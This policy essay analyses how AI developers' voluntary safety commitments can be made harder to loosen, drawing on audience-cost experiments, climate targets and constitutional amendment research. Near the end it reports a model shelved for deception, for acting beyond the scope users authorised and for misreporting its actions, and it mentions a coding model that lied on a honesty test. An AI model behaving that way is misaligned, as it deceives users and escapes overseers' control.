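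These laws cover investors' losses, which may have little to do with harm to the public. If Anthropic openly dropped a red line and its shares rose, shareholders would have no loss to sue over, however dangerous the decision was. Courts also tend to treat broad ethical statements as aspirations. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard investors after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code, partly because the code didn't promise that everyone would follow it.

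A drafter who wants the law to help should therefore include statements that would be easy to disprove if they were false, such as "Between January and June, the named tester cleared every model above this threshold before we released it."

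## Reputation and audience costs

A developer may keep a legally unenforceable promise if the people watching would punish it for backing down. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. They developed the idea to explain international crises, in which governments also make promises that nobody can enforce.

### How a public commitment can bind

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance between governments. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. A bluffing leader therefore has a reason to back down early, so a government that keeps escalating is probably willing to fight. The audience cost can also become so high that a leader who would have backed down earlier now prefers war.

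*Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (Slantchev 2012) points out that Fearon assumed audience costs without explaining why anyone would impose them. This is hard to explain because punishment can also hurt the audience. For example, an employee who resigns over a dropped red line gives up a salary and usually doesn't get the red line restored.

Suppose an AI developer would gain g by dropping a commitment, an audience would notice with probability n, and the audience's reaction would then cost the company L. Fear of the reaction protects the commitment only if n × L is greater than g. If the gain is $300 million and an outcry would cost $1 billion, the chance of an outcry has to be above 30 percent. A persuasive excuse reduces L. If the audience likes the change, L is negative and the company benefits when people notice.

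### Experiments on broken promises

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using experiments within opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In others, the president threatened to intervene but did not follow through. Tomz also varied details such as the invader's motive and power, and whether the president had only spoken or had also displayed or used some force.

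The United States stayed out in every version, but the president had 16 percentage points less support after making an empty threat. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72 percent said it was because the president had said one thing and done another.

A later experiment is closer to the case of an AI developer, because a red line is a promise not to do something. *Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) gave 2,226 Americans a similar story, but in some versions the president promised to stay out and then sent troops. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information, and that military experts agreed.

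| What the president said and did | Approval with no reason given | Approval with new information |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| Threatened to intervene but stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened to intervene and sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| Promised to stay out but sent troops | 41% | 51% |

The president was 12 points less popular when he sent troops after promising to stay out than when he sent them after making a threat. With new information, the difference was 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Failing to carry out a threat lowered his popularity more, by 22 points, but with new information he was more popular than if he had never made the threat.

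This is discouraging for anyone relying on reputation to protect a red line, because a developer can nearly always cite new information. But the respondents never heard anyone dispute the president's reason. A developer's explanation may meet more resistance if outside experts have examined it first.

### Whether real audiences punish

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders rarely made threats clear enough to commit themselves. They left the time, place and kind of response open, so they could later argue that the opponent had done something the threat didn't cover. Voters also cared more about the policy than about whether the leader was consistent. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader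 for failing to carry out a threat.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion, arguing that democratic leaders avoid public commitments that would limit their options, and that their opponents take little notice of such commitments. Slantchev replies that these claims are hard to reconcile, since leaders would have no reason to avoid commitments they could break without consequence. He also cites one of Trachtenberg's own cases, in which the German government stirred up nationalist feeling over Morocco in 1911, then suffered heavy political damage for accepting what the public saw as a humiliation.

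Selection bias also makes audience costs hard to observe. Leaders who expect severe punishment for breaking a promise will avoid making it or will keep it, so historians will find few examples of severe punishment even if leaders fear it. Similarly, a list of AI developers that dropped a red line and suffered nothing would leave out any that kept theirs because they feared the consequences.

Both sides' arguments fit what developers do. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to meet public targets suggests that embarrassment matters inside Anthropic. But the company's roadmap is non-binding, which leaves it the flexibility that Snyder and Borghard saw leaders keep. Their point about policy preferences also applies, because an investor who never wanted a pause commitment won't punish a company for dropping it.

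### Who is watching an AI developer

| Audience | What it can withhold | Whether it would notice a change |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Their work, and their silence | Usually, though perhaps not a new definition in a technical appendix |
| Recruits | Their acceptance of a job | Only if it made the news or a friend inside told them |
| Customers | Purchases and renewals | Rarely, unless their contract requires notice |
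| Investors | Money and, in some cases, votes | If it affected revenue or legal risk |
| Regulators | Government contracts and goodwill, but seldom permission to release | Within days in Europe; in California, once the developer publishes it |
| Journalists | Favourable coverage | A large change, or a small one that someone points out |
| Safety researchers | Endorsement and cooperation | More often than other outsiders |

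Safety researchers are the outsiders most likely to read a revised framework closely, but a developer can usually manage without their approval. Customers and investors could hurt it far more, but few of them would compare two versions of a policy. Staff can both notice a change and hurt the company over it. OpenAI's employees showed this power in 2023, though they used it against the board that was supposed to restrain the chief executive.

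Audiences can also disagree about whether a developer should keep a commitment. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping two restrictions on the use of its models, and a customer that wants a more powerful model may welcome a weaker safety framework. A drafter should therefore ask which audience wants the commitment kept and whether that audience will hear about a change.

### Reactions to Anthropic's February 2026 change

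When Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, *TIME* reported it the same day, according to The AI Monitor's *The Voluntary Brake*. The Center for AI Safety complained in *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* that no leading developer now had a robust commitment against releasing AI it considered highly dangerous. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had seen an early draft, was milder. In a comment to *TIME*, reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), he saw the change as a sign that Anthropic thought it had to "shift into triage mode" because safety methods were falling behind.

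Two prominent resignations that year are weak evidence of a penalty for the change. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left about two weeks before Anthropic published the new policy, so he wasn't reacting to the published text, though he may have known what was coming. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that he said his team faced constant pressure "to set aside what matters most".

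Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), his posts accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. But Coxon objected to the race towards superintelligence, and *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions the dropped pledge only as background. It also reports that he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine.

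The episode still shows how much attention one employee can attract. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public interest in AI risk surged after Coxon's post and how the companies' own chief executives then increased it by calling for a slowdown. A developer that wants to loosen a red line therefore has reason to worry that staff might resign publicly, even if few ever do.

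Any effect on sales or valuation is much harder to isolate. Anthropic published the new policy on the day it received the Pentagon's ultimatum over military use, and some reports covered both events together, including NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*. A customer reading them could have thought less of the company for one decision and more of it for the other. The change didn't prevent a large share offering in November, but investors might have paid more for a company with a firmer promise.

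The effect on regulation is unclear for a similar reason. Sanders announced his bill after Coxon's resignation, half a year after the policy change, and aimed it at the whole industry.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed things it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

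Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI in an increasingly competitive world. Reporters noticed the deletion the same day, and human rights groups condemned it. The old pledge was short and plain, so people could see what Google had removed without technical knowledge.

That April the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a union, partly because of the change. This reaction was much smaller than the revolt of 2018. Google's employees may also have felt less secure by then, because the company had laid off thousands of people since 2023 and had fired about 50 in April 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government.

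The share price of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about 7 percent the day after the change. Alphabet had also just reported disappointing cloud revenue and announced plans to spend $75 billion in a year, which explains the fall much more plausibly than an audience cost does. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million, but this doesn't show that dropping the pledge benefited Google, because Anthropic won a contract of the same size while keeping its restrictions.

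### Missed climate targets

Corporate climate targets provide a much larger sample. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. They found that 633 met their targets, 88 failed, and 320 never disclosed the result. Finnair was among the companies that didn't disclose a result. It had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

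The researchers found news coverage of only three of the 88 failures, and none of the disappearances. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. But of the 78 such reports the researchers found from companies that had missed their commitments, only 26 acknowledged the failure.

On average, companies that missed their targets saw no significant change in share price, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals on the environment. Announcing the targets had earlier improved their media sentiment and environmental ratings.

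Two of the three companies whose missed targets made the news seemed to suffer. After the headlines, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8 percent and FedEx's fell 4.2 percent relative to what the researchers expected, and both faced shareholder proposals the following year. Two cases can't establish that the headlines caused the losses. Even if a headline always cost a company 5 percent of its value, a 3-in-88 chance of one would make the expected loss less than 0.2 percent.

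Jiang and colleagues warn that this may punish companies that admit failure more than those that hide it. They also found that targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure. One possible reason is that companies under more scrutiny would rather remove a target than miss it. California's law gives AI developers a similar incentive to amend a red line before breaking it.

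Media attention seems to help. Targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and among companies whose emissions received more media coverage. This fits *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, which identifies a free press as an important influence on the penalties political leaders face for backing down.

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and reporters watch them closely, so a well-known red line is unlikely to disappear as quietly as an airline's emissions target. The climate evidence is a better guide to the dozens of smaller changes in a typical revision, which journalists rarely cover individually.

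### Raising the cost of a retreat

Levy and colleagues suggest that people may have punished broken promises to stay out of a conflict less than empty threats because the promise named no conditions. Respondents could take it to mean that the country would stay out "at this time". The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it is a good reason for a drafter to state what the developer won't do, which models the promise covers and how long it lasts.

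Because a plausible reason can remove most of the penalty, the developer should also say in advance which reasons would justify a change. It might accept a flaw in the test, for instance, but not a rival's launch. If it later relied on a reason it had ruled out, critics could quote its earlier statement.

The promise also needs a named owner. In the experiments, respondents judged one president, but responsibility for a corporate policy can spread across a board, a committee and a safety team until nobody in particular has broken a promise. One senior executive should sign the commitment, and the same person, or a named successor, should have to explain any change to staff before the vote. A suitable text might read:

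"We will not release a model above this threshold until the named tester has published its clearance. A competitor's release is not a reason to change this promise. The executive named below will answer employees' questions before the board votes on any change, and employees may quote this paragraph in public."

The last sentence matters because employees may be unsure whether they can discuss an internal dispute. The AI Monitor notes that voluntary commitments give staff language to use when leaders move away from those commitments. With permission to quote a public sentence, a worried employee can object without revealing secrets or resigning.

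To prevent red lines from disappearing unnoticed, the company should keep a dated list of every red line it has adopted, including those it has dropped. Each entry would show whether the commitment is in force, changed, missed or withdrawn. The company should update the list on fixed dates even when nothing has changed, so that a missing update is a warning. A fixed schedule also makes honesty less of a disadvantage, because the company can't report only its successes.

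Customers can also add some pressure. The AI Monitor advises them to ask a supplier which commitments bind it, when those commitments can change and whether customers will get notice. A customer that has built its own safety procedures around a supplier's promise has a practical reason to care when the promise changes.

### Outside monitors

Few customers or journalists will check the list themselves, so someone has to do it for them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a monitor called Watchtower that logs changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. It also looks for breaches, and Gallagher describes several in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

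In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The numerical limit made the problem easy to see but didn't stop the release, and xAI later abandoned it.

Vaguer wording made it easier for OpenAI to dispute an alleged violation. In February 2026 it released its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, and The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not fully put in place the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Two outside commentators disagreed with OpenAI, but nobody had the authority to settle the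 dispute before the release.

A monitor can expose a problem and get the company's explanation on record, but it can't make the company change course. A developer may also dismiss The Midas Project's findings as advocacy, because the group campaigns for stronger rules. Several monitors with different sponsors and views would help.

Developers could make monitors' work much easier. Zhu found nine cases in which a company had replaced a policy file with different text under the same address or version label, and had to get 14 files from the Internet Archive. A developer could keep every version online and publish a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It could also send each proposed change to subscribers on the day the notice period begins, so that monitors have time to alert the staff, customers and reporters who might object.

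## Does harder revision change what companies do?

No AI developer has adopted a rule that makes its red lines harder to loosen than to tighten, so nobody can directly observe the effect of such a rule. The best comparative evidence comes from constitutions. Hundreds of them have operated under different amendment rules, and researchers can count how often each one changed. Harder rules seem to make formal change somewhat rarer, at least where people respect the rules. It is much less clear how much of the blocked change happens by other means.

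### Amendment rules and amendment rates

Lutz (1994), in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, examined every amendment to the constitutions of the 50 American states since 1776 and checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. Constitutions were amended more often if they were longer and less often if their amendment procedures were harder. An equation with these two variables predicted amendment rates fairly closely.

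The measure of difficulty is the weak point. Lutz scored about 70 possible requirements and assumed, for example, that passing two legislative houses is twice as hard as passing one. Dixon and Richard Holden prefer to rank procedures without guessing how much harder each one is. Other scholars have built their own scores, but most correlate poorly with each other, so a country can look rigid on one scale and flexible on another.

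Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, concluded that a country's "amendment culture" predicts constitutional change better than its formal amendment rule does. Amendment culture means shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable. They had no surveys of those attitudes, so they used the rate at which the country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy. In their data, which covered up to 790 constitutions, the formal rules had no statistically significant effect.

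Richard Albert criticizes this proxy for amendment culture in *The World’s Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, pointing out that it gives the United States a frozen amendment culture because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation. Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, agree that culture matters but doubt that a single number can capture it. Tarabar and Young instead used cultural indices for 54 countries in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* and found higher amendment rates in cultures that are more individualistic and more comfortable with uncertainty.

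In the main rebuttal, *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021), Tsebelis argues that a country's past amendment rate is too close to the outcome being explained, so including it hides the effect of the rules. He limits his sample to 94 democracies because a dictator can ignore a constitution however hard it is to amend. His index adds up the approvals that an amendment needs. For example, Greece requires three-fifths of one parliament and half of the next, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. A one-standard-deviation increase in rigidity goes with about 0.06 fewer amendments a year, roughly a fifth of the 0.28 average.

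Tsebelis also found that a flexible rule permits frequent change but doesn't cause it. Nearly all countries with rigid constitutions amend them rarely, while countries with flexible ones vary widely in how often they do. India and Spain have similar scores on his index, yet India amends its constitution more than ten times as often.

AI developers vary in the same way. Anthropic needs its board's approval to amend its policy and has published nine versions. OpenAI's leadership can amend its framework unless the board objects, but Zhu found only two versions. Two companies are too few to be conclusive, but a company's habits seem to affect how often it revises at least as much as its formal rule does. An amendment rule will therefore be applied more often at a company that revises constantly than at one that doesn't.

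The constitutional evidence may also overstate what a supermajority rule does on a small board, because a supermajority is easier to reach in a smaller body. Dixon and Holden show this by supposing that each member votes by tossing a coin. A two-thirds majority then emerges 34 percent of the time in a body of six, but less than 1 percent of the time in a body of 100. By the same assumption, five or more directors on a board of seven would vote in favor 23 percent of the time. In yearly data from 41 American states, Dixon and Holden found that larger legislatures amended their constitutions less. In a cruder test on each state's total number of amendments, the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

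### Why flexible constitutions last longer

Evidence from constitutions gives drafters a reason to be cautious about choosing the hardest amendment rule that a board would accept. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, followed 792 constitutions adopted since 1789, about half of which lasted no more than 18 years. A constitution that was one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 percent chance of reaching its fiftieth year, compared with 13 percent for one that was one standard deviation harder.

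In their explanation, a leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids can obey it, amend it, obtain a favourable interpretation, or replace or suspend it entirely. Replacement becomes more attractive when amendment is hard. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela lacked the legislative support for an ordinary amendment, so each oversaw a new constitution that extended the presidential term. In the same period, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia got rid of their term limits by amendment, and those constitutions survived.

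Drafters should treat the 70 and 13 percent figures with caution because they depend on an estimate of how easy each constitution was to amend, and Ginsburg and Melton later identified flaws in their own earlier measure. Survival is also a poor test of whether a constitution restrains anyone. Brazil's constitution lasted, but its term limit did not stop the president who wanted another term. Mexico's one-term limit has held since 1917, which Elkins and colleagues attribute largely to the constitution's enormous legitimacy.

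A complete rewrite of a safety framework, like Anthropic's in February 2026, is the equivalent of a new constitution. Anthropic's amendment rule was fairly easy to meet, so the difficulty of amending didn't cause that rewrite. But a rule that obstructs small corrections and doesn't cover replacing the whole document would encourage more rewrites.

### Where blocked changes go

American constitutional law is the standard example of reinterpretation replacing amendment. According to *Is the United States Constitution Too Difficult to Amend?*, the legal scholar David Strauss argues that judges' decisions have replaced formal amendments, which are now so rare that they hardly matter. Yet Contiades and Fotiadou consider it "far from clear" that informal change becomes more frequent as formal change gets harder, and judges also reinterpret constitutions that are easy to amend.

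Google may have reinterpreted its commitment on when an updated model needs new tests. It promises in its framework to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Gallagher reports that the new version scored 84.6 percent on a test of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the group came to suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, Google avoided publishing new evaluations on time without amending its framework.

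The clearest apparent breach is xAI's release of a coding model that exceeded the company's 50 percent limit on lying. A supermajority rule for amendments would have made no difference, because xAI released the model without amending the limit. A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. The limit may have influenced that result, or the company may have been lucky.

A developer could also move the restricted activity to an affiliate or partner that had made no promise. The nearest documented AI case involves moving promises, rather than models, to a separate document. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law, and Gallagher complains that it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for an advocacy group, but readers can easily check the complaint against the two texts.

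Developers will seldom need to amend their commitments if they promise little at the start, such as to keep risk "acceptable." Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. All twelve developers scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept.

These cases show that companies can avoid a commitment without amending it, and they already seem to do so. The cases don't show that a harder amendment rule causes evasion, because they all arose while amendment was easy. But amendment is the easiest way to avoid a commitment, so a company that loses that option will probably use the others more.

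### One complete rule

A rule that combines the main devices for a listed red line might read:

"Loosening a listed commitment requires the trust's consent and the votes of five of the seven directors. The company must publish the proposal, with a list of every material change, at least 60 days before it takes effect. An outside reviewer chosen by the trust must publish an opinion before the board votes. A simple majority of directors may tighten a commitment at once. A new interpretation, a new definition, a move to another document and a replacement of the whole policy all count as changes. If it is unclear whether a change loosens a commitment, it counts as a loosening. This rule also governs changes to itself."

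Anthropic's revisions are the fairest test because Anthropic already has a trust that could give or refuse consent. The test assumes a board of seven and treats the affected provisions as listed commitments. Anthropic hasn't published the directors' votes or the trustees' opinions on any of these changes, so the results are judgments about what was likely.

| Revision | Likely effect of the rule | Assumption that matters most |
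|---|---|---|
| May 2025: fewer insiders covered by the security standard | Delayed by 60 days | Anthropic would not have proposed the change earlier |
| February 2026: general pause commitment removed | Exposed and delayed, or stopped | The trustees' opinion of the change |
| April 2026: research-automation threshold clarified | Delayed by 60 days | No group of directors or trustees would have held out |

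**The security standard.** The notice period would have mattered most here, unless Anthropic had published the proposal by March 23, 60 days before it released Claude Opus 4. In that case, the rule would only have made the change public, though the outside reviewer would have had time to examine the company's reasons. The vote would have stopped the change only if three directors had opposed it, and there is no sign that three did.

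With 60 days' notice, the removal of the pause commitment would have taken effect on April 25 instead of February 24. Anthropic said that the situation in which pausing alone would backfire had not yet arisen, so the extra two months might not have delayed any model. But they would have kept in force the old requirement to write an affirmative case for any model that crossed the earlier research-automation threshold.

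The trustees could have stopped the removal of the pause commitment by refusing consent. But they may have agreed with management that the commitment was unwise, in which case the rule would have exposed the decision without changing it. Even if they had refused, Anthropic could still have used the old policy's escape clause, so the rule could have kept the commitment in the policy without guaranteeing a pause.

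The complete rewrite would also have given the reviewer a lot of work. By Zhu's count, it weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. Most of the 56 would belong in the lower tiers, where the full procedure wouldn't apply, but someone would still have to sort them. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision would have been much easier to review. Of its 27 material changes, 21 strengthened or added a commitment, and a simple majority could have adopted most of them immediately.

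The April revision was a justified correction that clarified the threshold. Because it ruled out reading the threshold as a doubling in researchers' productivity, the rule would treat it as a loosening and delay it until June 1. If a model had doubled productivity but not progress in the meantime, Anthropic would have had to take precautions meant for a more dangerous model. Those precautions were fairly light by then, so the unnecessary burden would have been tolerable.

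### A small expected-value model

The rule is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the good changes it blocks or delays and the cost of evasion. The average value of the rule for each proposed loosening is

V = q × s × [(1 − e) × H − e × E] − (1 − q) × [t × D + (1 − t) × W].

Here q is the share of proposals that are harmful, and H is the harm if one takes effect. Compared with a simple majority, the rule blocks an extra fraction s of harmful proposals and an extra fraction t of sound ones. D is the loss when a sound change fails, and W is the loss from waiting 60 days for a sound one that passes. When the rule blocks a harmful change, the company gets the same result by evasion with probability e. Evasion adds a further harm E, because outsiders are less likely to notice a reinterpretation than an amendment.

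The values of s and t come from the earlier probabilities for independent directors and trustees. A harmful change passes 71 percent of the time under a simple majority. If five directors and the trust must agree, it passes about 13 percent of the time (0.42 × 0.30). The difference, s, is 0.58. A sound change almost always passes under a simple majority, but passes about 88 percent of the time under the full rule (0.97 × 0.90), so t is 0.12. Most sound changes that fail under the full rule fail because the trustees refuse.

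The other numbers are purely illustrative, in units where a harmful loosening costs 100.

| Assumption | Illustrative value | Point at which the rule stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposals that are harmful (q) | 40% | Below 17% |
| Share of blocked harmful changes that evasion achieves anyway (e) | 50% | Above 69% |
| Harm from a harmful loosening (H) | 100 | Below 52 |
| Extra harm from evasion (E) | 30 | Above 78 |
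| Loss from blocking a sound change (D) | 20 | Above 98 |
| Cost of delaying a sound change (W) | 2 | Above 13 |

With these values, the first part of the formula is 0.4 × 0.58 × (50 − 15), or about 8.1. The second part is 0.6 × (2.4 + 1.8), or about 2.5. The rule therefore gains about 5.6 units per proposal. Each figure in the last column is the result of changing one assumption and keeping the others the same.

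The assumption about evasion is the one most likely to reverse the result. Raising e from 50 to 70 percent would make the rule harmful, and nobody has measured e for any AI developer. By contrast, blocking a sound change would have to do almost as much harm as allowing a harmful one before the result reversed. So once a rule is moderately hard to satisfy, a drafter will usually gain more by closing other ways around it than by requiring a sixth vote. In the model rule, the sentence about interpretations and definitions may do more good than the sentence about five directors.

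The rule also depends on directors and trustees being independent. If all the directors follow the chief executive and the trustees always consent, the rule blocks nothing and loses about 1.2 units per proposal, because sound changes still have to wait. This figure slightly understates the rule's value, since the formula leaves out the chance that the notice period or outside review changes someone's mind.

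The model also leaves out the chance that a harder amendment rule will deter a company from adopting a red line at all. Suppose a red line would face two proposals to loosen it during its life, so the harder rule gains about 11 units in total, while never adopting the red line would lose 100. If the company would certainly adopt it under ordinary rules, the gain disappears once the harder rule creates more than about a 10 percent chance that the company won't. A trial period could keep that chance low. But a drafter who must choose between a firm promise under ordinary rules and a vague one under the full procedure should usually choose the firm promise.

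### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes hold back a model for safety reasons without an entrenched rule requiring it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short on safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The News International reports in *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) that the model could do more complex tasks with less human help.

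*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope users had authorised and at reporting what it had done. Jain said this fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI's published framework had no supermajority requirement, notice period or trustee's veto, so no entrenched amendment rule was needed to stop the release.

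People inside OpenAI ran tests, raised concerns and persuaded the company to give up a planned product. This is evidence against the view that a company will always put a launch ahead of safety concerns, and it fits Ginsburg and Melton's argument that attitudes can matter more than formal procedure. If every developer reliably ran such tests and acted on the concerns they raised, amendment rules would matter much less.

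The sacrifice was limited, however, because OpenAI still had the predecessor to sell. Deceptive or disobedient behaviour also makes a model less useful to customers, so safety and commercial interests partly aligned. They diverge more when a model is reliable for ordinary customers but could help a few people build a weapon. The public is also much more likely to hear about a cancelled launch than about a model released despite narrowly failing an internal standard.

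OpenAI's use of its discretion has varied from case to case. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex despite the dispute over whether its framework required more safeguards, but seven months later it chose cancellation. Outsiders can't tell from these two decisions what OpenAI would do with a model that was more profitable, more dangerous and only slightly below the bar.

OpenAI could make the September decision easier to repeat by turning it into a trial commitment. It could publish the two evaluations and promise not to release a model that does significantly worse on either than the model it replaces. Researchers will need to update the tests, so their details belong in the middle tier. The promise could move to the top tier after a year if it worked. A later leadership team that wanted to release a model like GPT-6.1 Astra would then have to persuade five directors and a veto holder,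 and the people who ran the tests would have 60 days to object.
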